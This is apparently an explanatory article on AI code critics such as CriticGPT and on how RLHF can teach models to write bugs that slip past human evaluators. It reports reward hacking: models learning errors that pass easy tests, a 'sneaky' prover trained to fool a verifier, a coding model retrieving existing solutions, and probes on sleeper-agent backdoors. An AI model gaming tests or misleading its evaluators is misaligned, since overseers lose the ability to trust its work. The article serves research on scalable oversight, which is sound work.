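            n25 -= 3
        elif note == 100 and n25 >= 1 and n50 >= 1:
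            n25 -= 1
            n50 -= 1
        else:
            return "NO"
    return "YES"
```

A customer who pays with a 100 needs 75 in change. The clerk should give a 50 and a 25 if possible, because every later customer with a larger note will need 25s in change. This program tries to give three 25s first. It still gives the right answer for every queue of six or fewer people, so an evaluator who tries four or five short queues will approve it. The shortest queues that expose the error have seven people, such as 25, 25, 25, 25, 50, 100, 50. The program gives its last three 25s to the sixth customer and can't serve the seventh, but a clerk who gave the sixth customer a 50 and a 25 could serve both.

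### Why the reward favours hidden bugs

If the model can solve a problem, the reward mostly favours correct programs. If it can't, every program it writes is wrong, but some still pass the two easy tests. Training then favours those programs, so the model learns to make errors that don't show up in easy tests.

In the example below, the model can solve 40 of 100 problems. Before and after training, evaluators approve 10% of the wrong programs that fail the easy tests and 70% of those that pass them.

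| Invented figures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong programs that fail an easy test | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong programs that pass both easy tests | 20 | 40 |
| Programs that earn the reward | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approve | 18 | 30 |
| False approval rate | 30% | 50% |

The false approval rate rises about as much as it did in the experiment, but only because the mix of wrong programs has changed, as in the earlier example of plain and subtle bugs. The reward also rises from 60% to 80%, although the model solves no more problems.

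Writing more tests of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Suppose a wrong program had a 50% chance of failing each simple test an evaluator tried before training. If the tests were independent, it would pass all three of three tests 12.5% of the time. If training cuts the chance of failure to 10%, it would pass three tests 73% of the time and five tests 59%. A single test with a long or unusual input may be more likely to expose the bug than several more simple ones.

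The contractors in the OpenAI study did something similar by hand when they kept rewriting a bug until the critic model missed it. They were trying to hide the bug, but training can produce hard-to-spot bugs without anyone intending it, as long as some wrong programs earn reward.

If this explanation is right, a stricter reward should reduce the effect. Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding the model only for programs that passed all the APPS tests, then had people judge its answers to 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. Evaluators' confidence also predicted more reliably whether they were right. This control is the best evidence that the problem came from the weak reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

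The researchers also tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the errors. Others had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe identified the flawed code with a score of 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on wrong programs from the RLHF-trained model. Perhaps the sleeper agent has an internal signal for when to write a flaw, while the RLHF-trained model has only learned habits that earn reward. If so, a tool that detects deliberately inserted flaws might not detect flaws that training reinforced by accident.

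### How far the result can be trusted

Nine of the study's ten evaluators, a small group, made more errors on the trained model's programs. That would happen only about 1% of the time if each were equally likely to get better or worse. But the paper's test of whether the average error rate rose gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The sampling procedure implies that the false approval rates are based on about 100 problems. If each program received one independent verdict, the 18.3-point increase would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it is more certain that the rate rose than by how much.

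The time limit probably mattered too. Evaluators used about nine of their ten minutes on average, so many may have stopped testing because they were running out of time. OpenAI's contractors typically took five times as long to review a piece of code. Still, other evaluators have been similarly lenient. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce code from language-modelling research, reports that human annotators often labelled unfamiliar but plausible code "logically correct" even when its output was wrong.

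The published criticism mainly concerns the training setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the experiment's code and found that it cut off the descriptions of roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. They argue that the token limit may have pushed the model towards denser programs, which would be harder for people to read.

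A model given only part of a problem can seldom solve it, but may still learn to pass two easy tests. Cutting off the descriptions would therefore make more problems unsolvable and exaggerate the increase in false approvals, although the mechanism would be the same. However, correctness rose when the researchers rewarded the model for passing every test, presumably with the same limits in place, so the limits didn't prevent it from learning to solve more problems. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming result.

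Their criticism weakens the other half of the study more. There, a model answered questions about long stories, the reward came from models trained on human judgements, and false approvals rose by about 24 points. But the code had shortened the stories so much that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model didn't receive the story. Chandna and colleagues retrained with full stories, a newer model and different prompts, using one of the two reward models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The original researchers replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that training software commonly cuts off long inputs.

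The programming result has held up better than the story-question result, but the programming experiment used no human ratings in training. The story-question experiment used a reward learned from human preferences, but the problem disappeared in the only version that anyone has rerun with the faults corrected. Nobody appears to have repeated the programming experiment with a reward model trained on people's judgments of code.

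A reward model trained on people's choices might produce different errors, because it could favour tidy code, whereas the two-test reward doesn't penalise tangled code. Reviewers who rely on reading the code might find tidy programs with hidden bugs even harder to judge than tangled ones, though this is speculation.

### Other training methods and current coding models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training can make answers harder to judge even when the reward is accurate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), they trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

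This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' control, where a reward for correctness caused much less trouble. One likely reason is that the two rewards checked different things. The maths experiment's checker looked only at the final answer, so the working could be confusing or wrong without affecting the reward. In the programming experiment, the tests ran the program that the evaluators were judging.

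Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which estimated whether a solution was correct. They sometimes told the larger model to be "sneaky" and rewarded it for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing. They retrained the verifier between rounds, and the sneaky solutions became subtler. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while a later one mistranslated a single sentence into an equation. Contractors also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds, although the researchers warn that this pilot study had design flaws. If the result holds, people and small models miss some of the same errors, and training a model to fool a small verifier can also teach it to fool people.

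The same method also made correct solutions easier to check. When the researchers told the model to be helpful and rewarded it for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging them. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and far more of them were correct. But the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax".

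Developers of current coding models rely heavily on tests to assign rewards, and wrong code can still earn those rewards. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports that, in a random sample of 300 repairs that passed their tests during training, 87 were wrong, 97 were correct and 116 were undetermined, so between 29% and 68% of the sampled repairs were wrong.

A model can also earn the reward without doing the intended work. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team reports that its model retrieved an existing solution in about 4% of attempts at software tasks. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so the reward would tend to encourage the habit. The team added a check on task quality and a monitor for suspicious behaviour. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the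 share solved legitimately rose from 40% to 61%.

Errors that get past tests won't necessarily get past people. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the two tests imitated what evaluators checked, so programs that exploited the tests' weaknesses also exploited the evaluators' weaknesses. A larger test suite misses different errors than a reviewer does. For example, a reviewer might immediately notice that a repair changes the tests instead of the faulty code, but miss an edge case that the tests catch. A developer could check whether training makes a current model's bugs harder for people to see by giving reviewers wrong programs from several stages of the model's training and comparing the false approval rates.

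## How a critic model is trained and what it catches alone

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to review code, starting from the same saved copy of a GPT-4 model as ChatGPT. They used less computing power than OpenAI used to fine-tune ChatGPT. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, then writes a critique in a fixed format, with each comment following a quoted passage of the answer. The researchers kept the rest of the method close to ChatGPT's so that they could see what training on critiques added.

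### From ratings to a critic

The researchers first sampled several critiques of each answer. If the answer contained an inserted bug, the contractor who had inserted it compared three model-written critiques with a fourth made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique on bug inclusion and comprehensiveness, as described earlier, and also on nitpicks, fake problems, conciseness and overall quality relative to the other three.

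The reward model learned to predict only the overall rating. Contractors had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks, but each had to decide how heavily to weigh false alarms against real bugs caught. The reward model therefore learned their average view of that trade-off. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

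Knowing which bug had been inserted helped contractors judge whether a critique had caught it, but not whether the critique's other complaints were true. CriticGPT may therefore have learned to catch bugs more effectively than it learned to avoid false alarms.

### Why inserted bugs made better training data

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on critiques of unmodified answers. These critics did far worse on inserted bugs, which is unsurprising, but also on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. GPT-4 replaced the human raters in these tests because the researchers didn't think the results were worth a human evaluation.

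They suspect the cause was lower agreement among contractors who had no description of a bug. To use invented rates, suppose one critique catches a bug and another misses it, and contractors prefer the first 90% of the time when they have the description and 60% of the time when they don't. By the usual statistical standards, about 10 comparisons would be enough to establish the stronger preference, but the weaker one would take nearly 200. A modest loss of agreement can therefore make each comparison much less informative.

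Training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. Before the researchers added the search described below, its critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

That comparison was unfair to CriticGPT, because ChatGPT had much more training. The researchers therefore trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, for about as long as they had trained CriticGPT. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on naturally occurring bugs.

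### Force Sampling Beam Search

After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT was cautious, with fewer complaints that were more often right. McAleese and colleagues wanted longer critiques without having to retrain it, so they used a procedure they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It works as follows:

1. Insert the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it.
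2. Sample n = 4 continuations.
3. Keep the best k = 2 and force each to quote another passage.
4. Continue in this way for d = 4 rounds.

The first round has one starting point and produces 4 critiques. Each of the other three rounds has two starting points and produces 8. The total is

n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

The procedure then picks the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

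The bonus sets how much the reward model's score can drop for each extra passage before the shorter critique ranks higher. In the example below, critique B ranks above A if the bonus is above 0.15, and C ranks above B if it is above 0.3.

| Invented figures | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted passages | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Real bugs found | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1 | 2 |
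| Reward model's score | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Total with no bonus | **1.2** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Total with a bonus of 0.2 | 1.6 | **1.7** | 1.5 |
| Total with a bonus of 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | **3.3** |

McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, matched to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of critique length in the search. Larger bonuses made critiques more comprehensive but also led to more spurious claims. CriticGPT's standard setting is the 50th percentile, which produces the average of four comments mentioned earlier. Searching through ChatGPT's critiques with the same reward models worked less well, so the search needs a trained critic as well as a good way to score its output.

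The researchers don't know which bonus would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect separate human ratings at each bonus setting and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive.

Newer models can make a similar trade-off without a search. OpenAI adjusts its later code reviewer through instructions, which range from reporting only serious, high-confidence problems to reporting everything it can find. With special tools and access to the repository, GPT-5.1-Codex had higher recall and precision than GPT-5. OpenAI says CriticGPT shaped its methods, but considers it unsuitable for practical deployment because it was designed for simpler tasks.

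### What CriticGPT caught without a person

CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than ChatGPT did when prompted for a critique. To gauge the improvement, McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and plotted how often each missed a bug against its pre-training compute. This is the computing power used in the initial stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Larger models missed fewer bugs, with or without critic training. The researchers extended ChatGPT's trend and estimated that it would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT ran without the search.

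They call this extrapolation naive, and it extends well past the largest model they tested. It also applies only to inserted bugs, which resemble CriticGPT's training data. The factor would probably be smaller for naturally occurring bugs, where CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT.

For naturally occurring bugs, the researchers report which critiques raters preferred, not a catch rate. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. Both figures round to 63%, which the paper's abstract uses for the comparison with people and OpenAI's announcement uses for the comparison with ChatGPT.

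The margins of error in the paper are also narrower than usual, because they are 69% confidence intervals rather than 95%. At 95%, the first figure would range from about 58% to 67% and the second from about 57% to 69%. Both ranges are clearly above 50%, so CriticGPT did better in both comparisons, but its advantage could be fairly small.

CriticGPT's lead of about 90 Elo points over both ChatGPT and the contractors suggests that raters saw little difference between ChatGPT's critiques and the contractors' on these bugs. A model without critic training may therefore have had little or no advantage over contractors on the kind of bug that contractors had already shown they could find. On inserted bugs, however, raters clearly preferred ChatGPT's critiques to the contractors'.

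In the experiment with hard programming-competition problems, an early critic couldn't spot the bugs in the failing solutions. It wrote only one critique of each solution, and the researchers did not test whether writing many more critiques, or searching through them, would have found the bugs.

### False alarms

Both models invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than the contractors did. CriticGPT did so substantially less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as "quite high". The models that invented the most bugs also tended to catch the most real ones.

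One of the paper's examples involves code that a participant in the experiment by Perry and colleagues wrote to encrypt a message. Slightly shortened, and with the variables renamed, it runs:

```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES

def encrypt(message, key):
    box = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
    ciphertext, _ = box.encrypt_and_digest(message)
    return ciphertext, box.nonce
```

CriticGPT's output contained two specific criticisms. The first was that the code imports the library as `Crypto` instead of its "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`, which risks a clash with an outdated, insecure library. The second was that the code discards the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient check whether anyone has altered the message.

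The researchers say that at least one of the comments is hallucinated, but don't say which. The complaint about the tag is correct, because the underscore in the third line of the function discards the tag. The complaint about the name is more likely to be hallucinated, because the library's developers distribute it under both names, and a clash can occur only if the older library is also installed. But both complaints are specific, confidently worded and about security, so a contractor who didn't know the library would have trouble telling which was correct. The critique ends with a demand that the programmer fix everything it mentions.

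These comparisons don't measure how often CriticGPT would object to sound code, because both of the main test sets contained only answers with known bugs. The search would probably do badly on sound code, since it forces the critic to quote at least one passage, and any comment on a sound answer must be a false alarm or a nitpick. For the re-review of "flawless" answers, the researchers used CriticGPT without the search, so it could report that it had found nothing.

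*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports how five newer models judged whether short programs met their written requirements. The models rejected a substantial share of the correct programs even when asked only for a verdict, and the problem became severe with more elaborate prompts. Claude 4.5 often approved at most 6% or 7% of the buggy programs but rejected a moderate to high share of the correct ones.

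Some apparent false alarms turn out to be real bugs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on correct and incorrect patches (proposed repairs to existing software). In 18 of the 27 examined cases where a model rejected a correct patch, it had pointed out a real defect that the official repair also contained. Another five rejections cited real defects outside the scope of the request, although the people who classified the complaints often disagreed about that category. Only one cited a defect that definitely didn't occur. Researchers who relied on the official repair alone would have counted all 27 rejections as mistakes.

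### Knowing that code is wrong and explaining why

A model may be able to detect that code is wrong without being able to point out the bug. In earlier work at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues called the difference between these two abilities the discriminator–critique gap. The gap matters because a contractor who is told only that code is wrong has no specific claim to check, and so can't use most of the model's ability to recognise bad code.

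McAleese and colleagues looked for this gap using the classifiers they had trained to detect tampered code. A classifier's scores weren't especially good at predicting how well the critic would do, and critics could explain many bugs that the largest classifier had failed to detect. The researchers concluded that training a classifier was not enough to reveal which bugs a model can recognize, and they did not measure the size of the gap.

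*An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) tested LLaMA 3.2 and Mistral, two small models that people can run on their own computers, on real bugs from Python projects. They gave correct answers 43% and 44% of the time. Many of their other answers were partly right, flagging a problem but not identifying the bug or how to fix it.

In the Claude 5.5 experiment, models sometimes had the reverse problem: they explained the bug but gave the wrong verdict. In 163 reviews, a model named a specific concern about how the patch worked but passed the patch anyway. Haiku, one of the models tested, accepted 28 wrong patches at a high effort setting and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The researchers did not determine why.

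Those 16 reviews would count as catches in the OpenAI study, where a critique only has to mention the bug, but as false approvals in a study that records verdicts. A person who reads the comments might still reject the patch, but an automated system that uses only the verdict would accept it.

### Training critics with code that runs

Some newer methods replace the human ratings with a test that a computer can run. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a model trained to find bugs in short Python programs. The researchers copied correct solutions to 974 problems and made one change in each copy, such as swapping a comparison or moving an index by one. They kept only the copies that failed at least one hidden test, which left 7,358 bugs.

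The model could call a program correct or give a counterexample, meaning an input on which the program goes wrong. A computer checked each counterexample by running the original and altered programs on it. The model received a reward of 0.3 for calling any program correct, even a buggy one, and a reward r that could be larger or smaller for a valid counterexample. It received nothing for an invalid counterexample.

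The model does better to try when p × r is more than 0.3, where p is its chance of giving a valid counterexample. With r = 1, it should try when p is above 30%, and with r = 0.5, only when p is above 60%. So r works much like the bonus in OpenAI's search, except that the researchers set it during training. A convincing but false explanation earns nothing, which removes one of the main weaknesses of human ratings. But the method needs a correct program to compare against, and McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that would also work without one.

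*ExecCritic* (2026) applies a similar idea to larger projects. The model reads a description of a problem and writes a test for it. It earns reward if the test captures the problem and distinguishes correct repairs from incorrect ones. Before this training, it learns the format by imitating a stronger model.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains a model to insert bugs, an idea McAleese and colleagues had left to future work. It uses the bugs to train a model that repairs code rather than one that writes critiques. The bug-inserting model's reward depends on the quality and difficulty of its bugs. Some of the training bugs come from the repair model's own failed attempts, so they are natural mistakes rather than deliberate ones.

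### How many known bugs current models find

Recent tests give much more precise catch rates than the OpenAI study, but the rates vary widely. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected changes to open-source software that had introduced a bug someone later confirmed and fixed. Models reviewed each change without being told it contained a bug. Claude Opus 5 named the known bug among its five most serious findings 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier.

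Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs when reviewing the change, and the other half were found only after the project had accepted it. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second, so the bugs that people missed were also harder for the model. The two groups may differ in other ways, since one came from review comments and the other from later bug reports, but the result suggests that people and models still miss some of the same kinds of bugs.

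*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates. It tested model reviewers on 174 changes to Python projects, each with one bug that was found later. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs when the model criticised and revised its own review. This step improved detection for all four models tested, by 3 to 13 percentage points depending on the model and on which other model judged the results.

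The 72% and 33% figures could both be right, because the two studies used different methods. Pereira and colleagues tested older models and took none of their bugs from comments that reviewers had made before the change was accepted. Their simplest set-up showed the model only the proposed change, whereas Yang and colleagues let it explore the rest of the project. Both studies used language models to decide whether a review had named the bug, which adds some error. When Pereira and colleagues checked this step, one model used as a judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 72% of the comments, but the experts didn't agree with each other much more often.

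A reviewer can also write useful comments while missing most of the serious bugs. Pereira and colleagues rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial review tool, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Users who judged it by the usefulness of its comments would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still shows a steep trade-off between catches and false alarms. GPT-5.2 found 47% of the listed issues, but only 7% of its comments matched one, so a person would have to read about 14 comments for each match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 43% of the issues, and 9% of its comments matched one. When it worked as an agent that decided which files to read, 40% of its comments matched, but it found only 10% of the issues.

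Models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 1,114 of the 1,505 comments on the list, which engineers then checked. This probably raised those two models' recall, because they had already found some of the issues they were tested on. The true precision could be higher than reported, because a valid comment that wasn't on the list counted as wrong.

### Bugs that break an unstated rule

More computing power helps less when a model doesn't know the rule that the code breaks. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of a few small functions. Claude found all the textbook errors but missed some that required specialist knowledge. In a further experiment, Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q each reviewed five functions with specialist bugs, five times per function, without a specification.

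| Rule that the function should follow | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Electricity billing | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

The reviewers caught the bug in 57 of the 100 reviews. All but one of the entries are 0/5 or 5/5, so whether a reviewer found a bug depended almost entirely on the bug and the model. The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five reviews of that function, Claude asserted that the swapped times were the correct rule.

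The experiment is far too small to estimate how often models miss such bugs in practice. Zietsman chose the bugs to test his hypothesis, and two of the four reviewers are based on Anthropic models. Small clues also affected the results. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug five times out of five until Zietsman removed an unused line of code that hinted at it. In an earlier experiment, he had to rewrite the functions' descriptions because they stated the rules that the code broke.

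Still, the pattern suggests a limit to methods such as OpenAI's search. If a critic has a 30% chance of mentioning a bug in each critique, at least one of 28 independent critiques will almost certainly mention it. If the critic hasn't learned the rule that the code breaks, all 28 may miss the bug, and a reward model with the same gap would have no basis for scoring a critique that caught it higher. A second model can help if it has learned the rule, as Gemini had with the fuel reserves. But none of the four models had learned the rule about diagnosis codes, so exposing that bug would have required a written specification or a person who knew the rule.

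## Whether critiques help human reviewers catch more without more false alarms

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help contractors rather than replace them, so the bugs it catches on its own are only part of the result. A contractor who reads a critique has to accept the real bugs, reject the invented ones, and keep looking for any it missed. Contractors who believe its false alarms or stop searching too early could do worse than they would without a critique.

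### Flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier OpenAI experiment that used summaries instead of code. The researchers trained a model to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries, each answering a question about a longer text. People then listed as many flaws in summaries as they could, some working alone and others also seeing eight critiques from the model. Those who saw critiques could copy them into their own lists with one click, and they left about 85% of the copied critiques unedited.

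Some of the summaries contained a deliberate flaw, much like an inserted bug. In one text, soldiers came to take a girl's father, but the misleading summary said they came for her mother. The writers of the misleading summaries later checked whether other people had found the flaw, and judged whether those people's other complaints were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With eight critiques |
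|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid complaints per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

People found the deliberate flaw much more often with the model's help, though they still missed it more than half the time. Each detection rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be about 4 to 32 points.

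With critiques, people raised about 70% more false alarms, but their valid complaints rose too, so precision hardly changed. Precision matters most to someone deciding how far to trust each complaint, while the number of false alarms matters more to someone rating the answer, because any false alarm can lower the rating. People found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries when they had critiques, compared with 54% without them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nitpicks may explain some of that drop, since most of the extra complaints were about minor flaws.

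The critiques didn't add much time. In an earlier test, people spent 6.3 minutes per summary with either eight critiques or none, but found 1.31 flaws per summary with the critiques and 0.74 without. With four critiques, they found 1.06 flaws in 5.8 minutes.

Raters found the model's critiques less helpful than human-written ones. The model's critiques probably still helped because the texts were long and the researchers had told people to read only as much as they needed, so a critique could mention something in a passage the person had skipped. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which summarizes the study, acknowledges that the task isn't really difficult, since people need only about 10 minutes to evaluate a summary.

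### Contractors who start from CriticGPT's review

McAleese and colleagues tried the same kind of help on code. They gave contractors a review form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments, which the contractors could keep, edit, delete or add to. The contractors mostly filtered the comments, often keeping them unchanged or deleting them, and less often edited a comment or added a new one.

On the Human Detected Bugs, contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. Their rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs was between the rates for contractors alone and CriticGPT alone. The researchers show these results only in charts, so the size of each difference is uncertain.

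Contractors with CriticGPT's help raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided contractors. This increase was hard to avoid because unaided contractors raised few false alarms and CriticGPT raised many. A contractor would have had to delete nearly all of CriticGPT's false alarms to match the unaided rate.

The teams of contractors and CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone could have done with different search settings. Reducing the search's bonus for long critiques leads to fewer false alarms but also less comprehensive critiques. The contractors removed false alarms with less loss of comprehensiveness, presumably because they could check a comment against the code, run the program or look something up.

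A simple formula shows how these results fit together. Suppose the critic catches a share m of the bugs. The contractor keeps a share a of the comments that identify a real bug, and finds a share s of the bugs that the critic missed. Together they catch

m × a + (1 − m) × s

In the example below, the contractor keeps 90% of the correct comments, finds 20% of the bugs the critic missed, and deletes half the false alarms.

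| Invented figures | Contractor alone | Critic alone | Contractor with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught | 40% | 75% | 73% |
| False alarms per review | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.85 |

The contractor loses about 8 points by deleting correct comments and gains 5 by finding bugs that the critic missed, so the combined rate is close to the critic's own. The contractor also adds 0.1 false alarms per review. This resembles what OpenAI found. The contractor helps mainly by removing false alarms.

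When other contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them, they preferred the team's critique to an unaided contractor's 60.4% of the time (95% confidence interval about 56% to 65%). If the help had made no difference, the figure would have been 50%. It measures preference, not how many more bugs the teams caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided contractors' at a similar rate, 62.8%, so there is no sign that the contractors' editing made the critiques more popular.

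### Choosing the correct program

A more comprehensive critique is useful for training only if it leads to a better verdict. To test whether critiques improve verdicts, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors a critique of each program in the pairs of competition programs described earlier. The results were "broadly negative", with a small improvement that was not statistically significant.

The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because ChatGPT had many attempts at each problem, while the critic had only one at each critique. Suppose ChatGPT solves a problem once in 50 attempts. The researchers can find a correct program by sampling enough answers and running the tests, but the failing program contains a mistake that ChatGPT makes nearly every time. A critic based on a similar model is unlikely to notice that mistake in a single attempt.

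The set-up probably also made the critiques hard to use. One program in each pair passed all the tests, so any claim that it gave a wrong answer was probably a false alarm. If the critic complained about both programs with equal confidence, the critiques didn't help the contractor tell which was correct, and the contractor could not run the code to find out.

The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. If contractors picked the correct program 60% of the time on their own, and the critic convincingly identified the real bug in one pair out of ten, their accuracy would rise only to 64%. Researchers would need about 2,300 choices with critiques and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

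Before Saunders and colleagues settled on asking people to list flaws, they had people compare answers, and treated the combined verdict of five unaided people as correct. Human-written critiques made individuals significantly more accurate. Model-written critiques helped people compare answers faster but improved their accuracy only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

In both studies, the evidence that model-written critiques help people list flaws is stronger than the evidence that they help people choose the better answer, which is what RLHF depends on. The success of the human-written critiques is encouraging because it suggests that a good enough critique can help people choose better.

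### Professional developers with ChatGPT's review

The 29 developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues found a median of 50% of the inserted problems without help. In two other conditions, they started from an existing review. One kind was written by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, in response to a one-sentence prompt. The other kind listed every inserted problem. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was generated automatically. They analysed 24 of the developers' reviews from each condition, covering the same programs.

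| | No review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Average problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept an average of 89% of the problems in ChatGPT's reviews, so they reported more problems, but they didn't find more of the inserted ones. Two other developers rated each problem's severity from 1 to 3. The inserted problems averaged 2.2, the additional ones that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and those from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's low-severity comments praised a method's logic and suggested that it "might benefit from comments".

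Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's reviews helped developers report more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones. They didn't count false alarms, and a developer who keeps one of ChatGPT's comments may be wrong to think it has merit, so the experiment doesn't show whether false alarms increased.

The reviews didn't save time either. On average, developers took longer with a review than without one, even when everything in it was correct, though the differences in the table aren't statistically significant. Developers had to read each comment and work out whether it was true.

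The researchers also found signs of anchoring, where people stay too close to the first suggestion they receive. Developers who worked alone commented on a wider range of lines and differed more in where they found problems. In a number-conversion program, for example, three developers working alone raised eight problems in places where neither of the others had commented, while three who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three.

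Besides anchoring, overlap between ChatGPT's findings and the developers' own could explain why the detection rate stayed at 50%. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the inserted problems on average. If the developers would have found all of those anyway, the reviews would have added nothing, and the rate would have stayed at 50% even if they searched as hard as before. If instead they had kept everything ChatGPT found and still caught half of what it missed, they would have found 71%. The narrower range of lines suggests that they did search less widely, but overlap could still account for some of the shortfall from 71%.

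The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a problem, but the margin of error runs from halving the odds to doubling them. A developer who finds 50% of the problems alone might therefore find anywhere from about 33% to 66% with the review.

The results for the complete review show that developers will accept a correct list of problems, but they don't show how well developers checked the list. Every comment in the review was correct, so someone who kept them all without reading the code would also have scored 100%. Including some false alarms would have made the test better.

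### Why the help worked in one study and not the other

The critic was much better than the contractors in the OpenAI study, whereas ChatGPT was slightly worse than the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. This could explain most of the difference between the results. Suppose reviewers in both studies keep 90% of the critic's correct comments and find 20% of the bugs it missed. They would catch 73% of the bugs with a critic that catches 75%, and 49% with one that catches 42%, which is about what Tufano and colleagues' developers found without help. The 90% and 20% are invented, but the example shows that the results don't have to conflict.

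The two groups also needed different kinds of help. OpenAI's contractors sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, which a critic could supply. Tufano and colleagues chose programs that any experienced developer could understand, such as a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe, so ChatGPT could add less to what their participants already knew.

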